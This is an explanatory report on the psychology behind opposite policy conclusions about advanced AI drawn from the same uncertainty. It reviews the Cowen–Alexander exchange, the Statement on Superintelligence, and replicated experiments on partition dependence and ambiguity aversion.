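# Why people draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about AI: the psychological explanations and their evidence

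## One admission of ignorance, two opposite conclusions

People disagree sharply about whether to build advanced AI, meaning AI that would match or outdo humans at most intellectual work. Much of the disagreement concerns evidence, such as how fast the systems are improving and how well engineers can control them. But people who say there is no evidence to go on disagree too. Two people can both say that nobody can know how advanced AI will turn out, yet one concludes that development should stop or slow down and the other that it should go ahead. Each has drawn a directional conclusion, which is a verdict for one side based only on the premise that the outcome is unknown.

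Psychologists who study how people judge and choose when they know little have described several habits that might produce this split: treating unknown odds as fifty-fifty, avoiding unknown odds, judging harm from inaction less harshly than harm from action, relying on feelings or whatever example comes to mind, and interpreting evidence to fit what they want to be true. Whether any of these habits explains the split over AI is an empirical question. In this report, the risk-concerned are people who think catastrophe from advanced AI is a serious possibility, and the risk-skeptical are people who think it is remote or unproven.

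### Cowen and Alexander, March 2023

On March 27, 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on the blog Marginal Revolution. The Free Press reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), which argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow. Cowen says the same is true of AI for everyone, including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person best known for predicting that AI will cause human extinction. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. In his view, people who keep arguing about extinction talk themselves into an illusion of predictability, partly because destruction is so easy to describe. He concludes that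 "we should take the plunge."

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied the same month. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he reduced the argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He then looked for a better version and came up with three, but he thought none of them worked.

One version appeals to base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence one should put the chance of extinction near zero. Alexander replied that the answer depends on what one counts. None of a hundred major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity, which gives a rate of about 0%. In all of the dozen or so cases where a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one, it replaced its predecessor, which gives about 100%. Another version relies on counting scenarios,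 so if extinction is only one of a hundred ways things could go, its chance is 1%. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One can list dozens of harmless reasons for its visit, but the length of the list is no comfort. The last version treats anything unproven as false. Alexander compared it to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who found no studies of human-to-human spread and told people to relax.

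Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% rather than claiming ignorance himself, and he complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. He added that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. The argument was still continuing in late 2026, with the psychologist Steven Pinker as a new opponent. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) puts Alexander's published estimates between one in five and one in three.

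### A better case for Cowen

All three of Alexander's reconstructions are about what is probable, but Cowen's better argument is about what to do. Alexander quotes the passage on distant possibilities and then "take the plunge", leaving out the five paragraphs between them, where Cowen makes this argument by asking whether people should halt or slow AI given all this uncertainty. Cowen also raises the obvious objection, asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land.

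He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the long period of physical safety and slow technological change that Americans have enjoyed is ending, whatever anyone decides about AI. On this view, people can only choose whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI. He adds that AI could help against other existential risks, that waiting would give China the lead, and that no international agreement is within reach. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

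On this reading, Cowen's essay uses ignorance only to reject one reason for stopping. His case for proceeding rests on other premises, which are open to dispute, and a few of them are forecasts. He writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can predict even the medium term. He allows that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, which might justify his pessimism about treaties but not his forecast that a technology he compares to fire will be a net benefit.

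A different defense distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, from ambiguity, where they are unknown, as with a die that someone may have loaded in a way you cannot inspect. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) argued that it often leads people to talk past one another about AI. Some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others first discount it for the ways the whole model might be wrong. Ngo's example is someone two centuries ago who tries to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. Even after carefully considering every science they knew or could imagine, they would miss computer science. A person who takes such failures seriously might see almost no path by which humanity survives AI and still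 report a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of catastrophe, depending on how large a discount they think the subject deserves.

Ngo does not mention Cowen, but a commenter under the post connected the two. In the commenter's paraphrase, Cowen is saying that our civilization rests on being optimistic about this sort of uncertainty and letting people act on their own judgment, and that we should keep doing what has worked. This is a respectable position, and more a norm than a forecast. It also explains why Cowen declines to name a number, since he thinks any number would be more precise than anyone's knowledge allows.

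Uncertainty alone still doesn't get anyone to "take the plunge." Ngo thinks ambiguity often has little bearing on action, since the best plan is usually the one your actual models favor. Another commenter argued that doubting your model helps only if the view you fall back on is reassuring. Someone with a gloomy fallback can doubt their model and end up about as worried as before, so the paraphrased argument depends on the word "optimistic."

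### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence makes the opposite argument. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on October 22, 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), and a later list on the institute's website shows 134,015.

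The wording is stricter than most paraphrases of it. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it *can* be, so they would need to predict what its builders will do as well as have a method that works. Knowledge alone could not meet the condition about public support, since the public might understand the technology perfectly and still not want it.

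The admission of ignorance comes from the signatories quoted in the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, not from the sentence itself. (The release dates from the launch, though the institute's site now puts it in 2026.) The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, says nobody should release such a technology until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Fry's phrase has the same problem as Cowen's essay, because if a goal is truly unknowable, nobody yet knows that it is highly risky. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues from an estimate of the risk rather than from ignorance. He says the developers themselves give the technology a significant chance of causing human extinction.

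Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2026) calls for an international agreement to slow AI development globally. One reason it gives is that AI companies admit they don't fully understand what they are building.

### The missing premise

Strip away the extra premises and the two arguments look like this:

| | Proceed | Hold off |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Nobody knows whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. | Nobody knows whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. |
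| Default | Go ahead unless someone shows serious danger. | Wait unless someone shows safety. |
| Conclusion | Go ahead. | Wait. |

The premise is the same in both columns, but the conclusions differ because the defaults differ. A default is the belief or course of action that a person keeps unless given sufficient reason to change it. People seldom state their defaults, perhaps because these feel like common sense to them.

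Ngo describes in an endnote how people's views about the burden of proof can change the probabilities they report. When the evidence is ambiguous, an honest report would have three parts: yes, no, and "I can't say". In practice people add the third part to whichever side they think does not carry the burden of proof. Suppose someone gives catastrophe 10%, a good outcome 30%, and leaves 60% as "can't say". If they think those who predict catastrophe have to prove it, they add the 60% to the good outcome and report a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they think those who promise safety have to prove it, they add the 60% to catastrophe and report a 70% chance of it, though they know nothing more than before. Ngo calls this practice unprincipled, which seems right, and it is easy to do without noticing.

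That is a default of belief, which is what a person takes to be probably true while the evidence is missing. A default of action is what the person chooses to do in the meantime. People often hold both. According to the podcast description Cowen posted on his blog, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people who fear that AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case (belief) and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain (action).

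A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't settle what they think should be done. Someone who thinks extinction quite unlikely may still want a prohibition because the loss would be total, and someone who thinks it quite likely may still want their own country to press on because a rival would otherwise get there first. Cowen has cited rivals more than once in arguing for proceeding, including in a March 2026 column in The Free Press, which warned that if the American government puts the brakes on AI, its enemies won't. Alexander's charge applies to conclusions about what will happen. "We don't know, therefore it will be fine" is a bad inference, and "we don't know, therefore it will be a disaster" is equally bad. Someone who says "we don't know, so meanwhile let's do this" is making neither inference. They may be wrong, but if so, their mistake is in the choice of default.

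It is hard to say what would overturn either default. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the Statement's "until" clause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. If he is right, the ban could block the research that might end it. A commenter on the piece asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads it more narrowly. He says it leaves ordinary AI alone and requires very low risk rather than proof of safety, since nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. Alexander also defended it, arguing that people can declare a shared aim first and work out the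 policy afterward.

The opposite default has a matching problem, because conclusive evidence of catastrophe might arrive only with the catastrophe. Cowen has looked for an earlier signal in financial markets. According to Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Cowen has been challenging people worried about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions one could invest in. Yglesias doubts that this can separate the two sides. The worried side expects AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes dangerous, so its investment advice, like the optimists', is mostly to buy.

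Uncertainty about AI can also lead to conclusions other than stopping or proceeding. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be. Because the stakes are so high, he concludes that as many people as possible should be thinking about the question, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

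### Testing the psychological explanations

If the two sides start from different defaults, psychological habits are an obvious candidate for explaining why. But such explanations are easy to invoke after the fact, and many well-known findings in psychology did not hold up when other teams retested them in the 2010s, so it matters how good the evidence for each habit is.

The basic check is replication, in which a new study repeats an earlier one to see whether its result recurs. A result can recur and still be too small to matter, so researchers also report an effect size. A common one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. With bell-shaped scores and *d* = 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. With *d* = 0.2 the figure is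 58%, not far above the 50% expected if the two averages were equal.

Published effect sizes tend to be too high because of publication bias: journals and authors tend to publish positive results and leave the others unpublished. The distortion is worst in small studies. With 20 people in each of two groups, the observed difference has to reach about *d* = 0.64 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.2 and only significant results are published, every published study of that size that finds the effect will report it as more than three times its true size.

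Two practices guard against this. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data, so they cannot quietly pick whichever analysis came out well. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan and the journal accepts the paper before the data exist, so publication does not depend on the result. A large registered report that finds no effect generally deserves more weight than several small, older studies that found one.

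Even a solid effect may have little to do with the split over AI. A psychological explanation has to pass three tests:

- **Is the effect real?** It should survive replication at a size that matters.
- **Does it predict opposite verdicts for the two sides?** A habit that makes everyone avoid unknown odds pushes everyone the same way. It can account for a split only if the sides differ in something else, for instance in which option they see as the one with unknown odds.
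- **Has anyone observed it in judgments about AI?** Most of the classic experiments used bets on colored balls, hypothetical vaccines or ratings of familiar hazards. People may well carry the same habits over to a technology that doesn't exist yet, but someone has to measure whether they do.

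## How people turn "I do not know" into a probability

The simplest way to turn ignorance into a probability is to treat possibilities you can't tell apart as equally likely, so that each of n possibilities gets a probability of 1/n. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, or, by an older name, the principle of insufficient reason. It works for dice because the six faces are an obvious list of the possibilities and the shape of the cube gives you a reason to treat them alike.

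Most questions don't come with an obvious list of possibilities, so the probability people get by treating each possibility as equally likely depends on the list they choose. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen, Alexander gives a 50% chance to a statement about which one knows nothing, such as "bloxors are greeblic," which treats two possibilities as equally likely. He rejects a 1% chance of extinction, which does the same with a list of a hundred. He objects that the scenarios on such a list are seldom equally specific or equally likely. For example, aliens who want to study us are a much broader category than aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years. That's true, but the same objection may apply to his 50%, since for all anyone knows, "not greeblic" is a much broader category than "greeblic."

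The 50% rule also contradicts itself when you apply it to several statements. If all you know about bloxors is that they come in a single color, the rule gives 50% each to "bloxors are red," "bloxors are blue" and "bloxors are green," for a total of 150%. To avoid this, you have to choose one list of possible outcomes and divide the probability equally among them, but ignorance gives you no reason to prefer one list over another. With AI, a list of two outcomes (extinction or no extinction) gives extinction 50%, and a list of four (extinction, stagnation, tyranny and prosperity) gives it 25%, though neither figure contains any information about AI.

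### Experiments with lists

People's probability judgments shift with the number of categories into which they divide the possibilities, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich tested for it in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by wording the same question in two ways. Some University of Chicago undergraduates judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't). Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. The median answers were 30% and 15%, according to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (2005).

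Fox and Clemen made the lists explicit in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field includes methods for getting probabilities from experts, how large the society would be in five years. Half of them saw five ranges, only one of which was above 1,000 members. The other half saw five ranges, four of which were above 1,000. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

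Perhaps people take the list of categories as a hint from whoever wrote it. To rule this out, Fox and Clemen gave business students two sets of ranges, one low and one high, and had each student use the last digit of a phone number to decide which set went with the NASDAQ and which with the Jakarta stock index, so the students could see that the pairing was arbitrary. Most of them knew nothing about the Jakarta index. The median probability they gave for it closing at 4,000 or below was 25% when that was one category out of four and 75% when it made up three of the four, exactly what equal probabilities for the four categories would give. For the NASDAQ, which they knew better, the figures were 25% and 50%, so knowledge reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

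### Did the results replicate?

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies as a registered report with 603 Americans. The original groups had been small, between 20 and 74 people each. These are the new medians:

| Event | Two-way wording | Many-way wording | Indifference over the longer list | Effect size (*d*) |
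|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 20% | 15% | 14% | 0.15 |
| IBM is tomorrow's best stock in the Dow | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.08 |
| The week's warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% | 0.48 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |

The weekday question checks whether the many-way wording simply lowers every answer. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the longer list should raise the answer, and it did. The IBM difference was not statistically significant, and the lacrosse difference was significant on only one of two tests. All the effects were smaller than in the original studies. The two-way wording also didn't get many people to say 50%. On the Sunday question, only 19% of people who saw that wording answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered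 within five points of one in seven.

The other failure concerned choices. Fox and Rottenstreich had asked people to choose between $10 for sure and $50 if a particular stock was the day's best performer in the Dow. With the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the many-way wording. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Their participants answered every question in one sitting and could not actually win the $50, so the original effect may need fresher participants or real stakes. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, whereas FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists it as mixed. "Mixed" seems the better word for explaining disagreements about what to do, since the effect on choices did not replicate.

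Some evidence comes from people betting real money. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports that the economist Colin Camerer and three colleagues, including Fox, found partition dependence in laboratory markets, in markets with traders from major financial institutions, and in nine years of horse-racing data. So the list can influence bets even when people have a good reason to get the odds right.

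### When 50% is not a number

Some people answer 50% to mean "I have no idea", without dividing the possibilities into two. Surveys that asked people for their chances of unlikely things, such as dying of breast cancer, had found unusually many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this excess to the blank space in which people wrote their percentage, where some used "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, warn that such answers are a problem for anyone who relies on people's stated probabilities.

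Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" would easily distort an AI survey. If nine respondents in ten put the chance of extinction at 2% and the tenth writes 50% to mean "no idea," the average is 6.8%, more than three times what nearly everyone said, although the median stays at 2%. In conversation, someone who calls AI catastrophe fifty-fifty can sound much more alarmed than someone who says nobody knows, even though they may mean exactly the same thing.

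### How far a list could move an estimate of AI risk

Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from equal chances and then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, write this as a weighted average:

judged probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × evidence-based estimate

Here *n* is the number of categories and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the equal split. Take someone whose evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, with *w* = 0.6. If they think in terms of catastrophe or no catastrophe, they will say 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. If they think of catastrophe as one of ten outcomes, they will say 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%. With more than twenty outcomes, the equal split is below 5%, so their answer falls below what the evidence supports.

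A long list can also favor the risk-concerned if most of its items are disasters. Someone who lists eight separate ways for AI to end in catastrophe and two for it to go well, and gives each the same probability, starts from an 80% chance of catastrophe.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, but the experiments allow a rough guess at real ones. In the Decision Analysis Society study, the equal split for "more than 1,000" rose by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, and the median answer rose by 15 points, which makes *w* about 0.25. The replicated Sunday question also gives about 0.25. The NASDAQ gives 0.5, and Jakarta gives 1. Here is the same 5% estimate with a strong pull and a weak one:

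| How the person lists the outcomes | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 32% | 16% |
| Catastrophe, and nine other outcomes | 8% | 6% |
| Eight kinds of catastrophe, and two good outcomes | 50% | 24% |

So two people with identical evidence could end up at 6% and 24%, even with the weak pull, if they have different lists of possible outcomes in mind. Someone asked "What is your p(doom)?", the usual slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, might consider only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, while someone thinking of Cowen's remark that every future is a distant possibility might list a great many.

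This explanation of the actual disagreement has problems, though. Alexander didn't get his 33% by counting outcomes, and Cowen gives no number. It also fits the more committed skeptics poorly. Some forecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and with *w* = 0.25 they would need a list of at least 250 outcomes to get that low. More likely, they give almost no weight to an equal split. Partition dependence should matter most for people who know little and have thought little about AI, as with the students and the Jakarta index. Even then, the opinion may shape the list, because a person who already expects disaster will find it easier to think of eight kinds of disaster.

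Testing this on AI would not be hard. Researchers could randomly assign people a list of either two or ten possible outcomes, ask for the probability of extinction, and then ask whether AI development should go ahead.

### Two percent, or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a related test on AI that varied the help people got with small numbers rather than the list of outcomes. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten real, unlikely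 events and asked again. The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI.

For AI, the estimate drops from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, which is a much larger change than any list of outcomes has produced. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a chance of one in 30 million means about 270. A government weighing costs and benefits would treat these as very different problems.

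The public may not really believe the smaller number. When the institute removed the lowest reference probabilities in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or they may be trying to say that the risk is very low. A blank percentage box has the opposite fault, since many people don't distinguish between 2% and one in 300,000 when they write a small number. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the reference probabilities on experts or on superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

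For the public, at least, either side could get the number it wanted by choosing the format. People concerned about AI risk can cite the 2% and skeptics can cite the one in 30 million, even though both figures come from the same respondents.

### Reporting the ignorance separately

One remedy is to represent ignorance with two numbers instead of one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

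Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. But that single number wouldn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which comes from not knowing what is on the other three faces.

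An expert's view then takes three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*), and ignorance. Lohn calculates the ordinary probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), so 25% might mean 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance, or 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 unknown. A policymaker would want to know which of these an expert meant. Lohn shows that a skeptic who says 0.1% and a worried expert who says 25% could even have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see *against* it. He grants that real experts probably differ on both, judging by the arguments they give.

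Ngo's three-part answer of yes, no and "I can't say" fits this scheme exactly. The 10% it can produce is the belief in catastrophe, and the 70% is the plausibility of catastrophe.

In principle, the scheme also avoids the problem of lists. With no evidence, every outcome has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, however many outcomes there are. People may not use it that way. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one, and both still depended on the number of categories. Combining experts' beliefs is also awkward. Suppose one expert's belief in catastrophe is 15% and another's is 20%. Their combined belief is 32% if the remainder represents ignorance, but about 4% under one standard rule if the remainder represents belief that nothing will go wrong.

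Lohn recommends still asking for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. As of May 2026, he had not seen anyone apply the measures to AI risk. If experts answered both questions and reported weak evidence each way, policymakers would still have to decide whether to act on the low belief or the high plausibility.

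## Ambiguity aversion: avoiding unknown odds

Suppose experts tell a government that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 40%, and they can't narrow it down. Many people give more weight to the higher probabilities in such a range. They prefer a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

Ambiguity aversion more easily explains why some people want to hold off on AI because nobody knows the odds than why others, who agree that the odds are unknown, want to go ahead anyway.

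### Ellsberg's two urns

The classic demonstration comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Imagine two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn A has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also has only red and black balls, but nobody tells you how many of each. You name a color, draw one ball, and win $100 if the ball has that color. Many people choose as follows:

1. When they bet on red, they would rather draw from urn A. If they are going by probability, they must think the chance of red from urn B is below 50%.
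2. When they bet on black, they would again rather draw from urn A. So they must also think the chance of black from urn B is below 50%.
3. Every ball in urn B is either red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%. Two numbers below 50% can't do that.

No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits both choices. Urn B is also no worse a bet, because you can toss a coin to pick your color, which makes your chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains.

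In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ruled out the possibility that people are indifferent between the urns and pick urn A, the known urn, only to break the tie. They made the known urn slightly worse, with 49 winning balls out of 100. At least one color in the unknown urn must then offer a better chance, so someone who still bets on the known urn isn't breaking a tie. They also cite a survey of 39 experiments of Ellsberg's type, in which slightly more than half of the participants on average were ambiguity averse.

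Ellsberg himself argued that people in this position act conservatively. They behave as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect the worst.

Ambiguity aversion differs from ordinary pessimism, and bets can distinguish them. Someone who thinks urn B has few red balls will bet on black, while an ambiguity-averse person avoids both colors. Likewise, suppose people are offered an even-money bet on whether an AI system will cause a billion-dollar accident before 2030. Someone who expects such an accident will bet on it, while someone who only dislikes unknown odds would rather bet on a coin toss than take either side.

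### A rule for unknown odds

Economists have proposed many formulas for choices like these. One of the simplest is the α-maxmin rule, which Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, credit to a 2004 paper by Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues. For each option, you work out the expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. You do this once with the worst probabilities you consider possible and once with the best, and then mix the two results:

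value = α × worst expected value + (1 − α) × best expected value

The number α (alpha) measures how much weight a person gives to the worst case, from 0 (they consider only the best case) to 1 (they consider only the worst). In Ellsberg's problem, the chance of drawing your color from urn B could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a person with α = 0.6 treats it as 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 100% = 40%. This is true for both red and black, and it is less than the 50% chance in urn A. The rule therefore allows a person to prefer urn A for both colors, which no single probability could explain.

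Now apply it to AI, with invented numbers. Building advanced AI is worth +20 if it goes well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is somewhere from 1% to 40%. The expected value of building is then:

- at 1%, 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8
- at 40%, 0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 100 = −28

Delaying has a known value of 0. Someone with α = 1 values building at −28 and delays. Someone with α = 0.2 values it at 0.2 × (−28) + 0.8 × 18.8 = 9.44 and builds. They have the same evidence and care equally about the outcomes. The first acts as if the chance of catastrophe were 40% and the second as if it were 8.8%, though neither believes that figure is the actual chance. The preferred choice switches from building to delaying when α rises above about 0.4.

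So people with different attitudes to ambiguity can reach opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. But people with the *same* attitude can too. Suppose delay is also uncertain. It might be worth −50, if a hostile country builds AI first or if people die of diseases that AI would have cured, or it might be worth +10, if researchers use the time to make AI safer. The options now look like this:

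| Weight on the worst case (α) | Build | Delay, if its value is known | Delay, if it could be −50 to +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9.44 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −4.6 | 0 | −20 |
| 1 | −28 | 0 | −50 |

If delay is uncertain, building is the better choice in every row, including the most cautious one. Two people with α = 1 will both choose the option whose worst case is less bad, but one who thinks of delay as safe will want to wait, while one who thinks of it as a gamble will want to build.

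This matches how the two sides talk. Cowen expects upheaval either way, so for him waiting also means facing unknown odds. Even an extremely cautious person who agreed with him might choose to go ahead with AI. Stephen Fry applies the word "unknowable" only to superintelligence, presumably because he sees the alternative as ordinary life continuing.

A person's conclusion therefore depends on both α and which option looks uncertain to them. The option that people think of as doing nothing may seem more certain than it is. This possibility is relevant to experiments that combine ambiguity with a status quo and to studies of vaccination decisions with missing information. People can also pick whichever end of a range supports the conclusion they already want, but that would be motivated reasoning, not an attitude to unknown odds.

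### Gains, losses and long odds

Most of the classic experiments offered people a moderate chance of winning money. AI catastrophe is a loss, and many people think it unlikely, so the results may not apply to it.

*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested this with 501 people, mostly in their twenties. Each participant picked a color before hearing anything about the experiment. They then chose between a bag with a known share of winning or losing chips and a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mix of colors. With two possible colors, the chance of drawing the participant's color from the unknown bag was 50% as far as anyone could tell, and with ten colors it was 10%. Some groups could win €20, and others could lose €20 of money the researchers had given them. Participants could inspect the unknown bag afterward, which gave them less reason to suspect a trick.

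In a second task, participants made a series of choices that showed what known chance they considered as good as the unknown one. Depending on the bet, 63% to 78% gave answers close enough to 50% or 10% that the researchers classed them as neutral. The table shows how many people chose the unknown bag in the first task, with and without these neutral participants.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (neutral participants left out) |
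|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

In the first row, people avoid the unknown bag, as in Ellsberg's problem. For a small chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, the whole sample shows no sign of aversion, and the minority with a clear preference leans toward the unknown bag. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes the usual pattern in terms of fear and hope. When a gain is likely, people fear that the unknown odds are worse than they look, and when it is unlikely, they hope the odds are better. Losses reverse the pattern, so people hope for better odds when a loss is likely and fear worse ones when it is unlikely.

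The last row, a small chance of a loss, is the closest of the four to how many people think of AI catastrophe, and the hardest to interpret. In the whole sample, 63% chose the unknown bag, significantly more than half, although earlier studies had led Kocher and colleagues to expect aversion. Among the 25 people classed as having a clear preference, only 28% chose it, which is the aversion the earlier studies predicted. The percentages imply that 39 of the other 48 chose the unknown bag, so that group can't have been entirely indifferent. The evidence in this experiment that people avoid unknown odds of an unlikely loss therefore comes only from the 25 people with a clear preference.

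AI also offers gains, so the bets in which people could either win or lose €10 are arguably a better comparison. A skeptic might see AI as a probable gain with a small chance of loss, and the results for that kind of bet conflict. When people chose directly between the bags, 58% took the unknown one, which is not significantly different from half. But in the second task, the median participant would accept a known 12% chance of losing to avoid an unknown chance that looked like 10%, which is mild but significant aversion.

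A person who expects disaster sees AI as a probable loss with a small chance of gain. For that kind of bet, 67% of people chose the bag with unknown odds, and the second task gave a similar result. This suggests that people who think AI will probably go badly should find some comfort in the unknown odds, because things may turn out better than they expect. If the uncertainty bothers anyone, it should be the people who think AI will probably go well. The actual disagreement looks more like the reverse, which makes it harder to explain by ambiguity aversion.

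Bets over €10 are very different from the risk of human extinction, but the finding that ambiguity aversion depends on the type of bet is enough to rule out a general rule that people avoid the unknown. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018), the journal version of the working paper, supports the same conclusion.

### A little ambiguity, and a lot

In real decisions, people usually have some evidence about the odds, unlike with Ellsberg's second urn, and the amount of evidence matters. In *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) gave each of 98 business school students eleven covered urns. The students knew nothing about the contents of one urn except that the number of red balls was a multiple of ten. For each of the other ten, they saw a sample of one to twelve balls, with larger samples making the urn less ambiguous.

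The researchers asked what percentage of the balls in a visible urn would have to be red for the student to find it as good as the covered one, and then asked the same about black. An ambiguity-neutral person's two answers add up to 100%. If someone answers 42% both times, the total is 84%, and the 16-point shortfall measures their aversion to ambiguity. The average shortfall was 16 points for the urn without a sample and 9 for the urns with samples.

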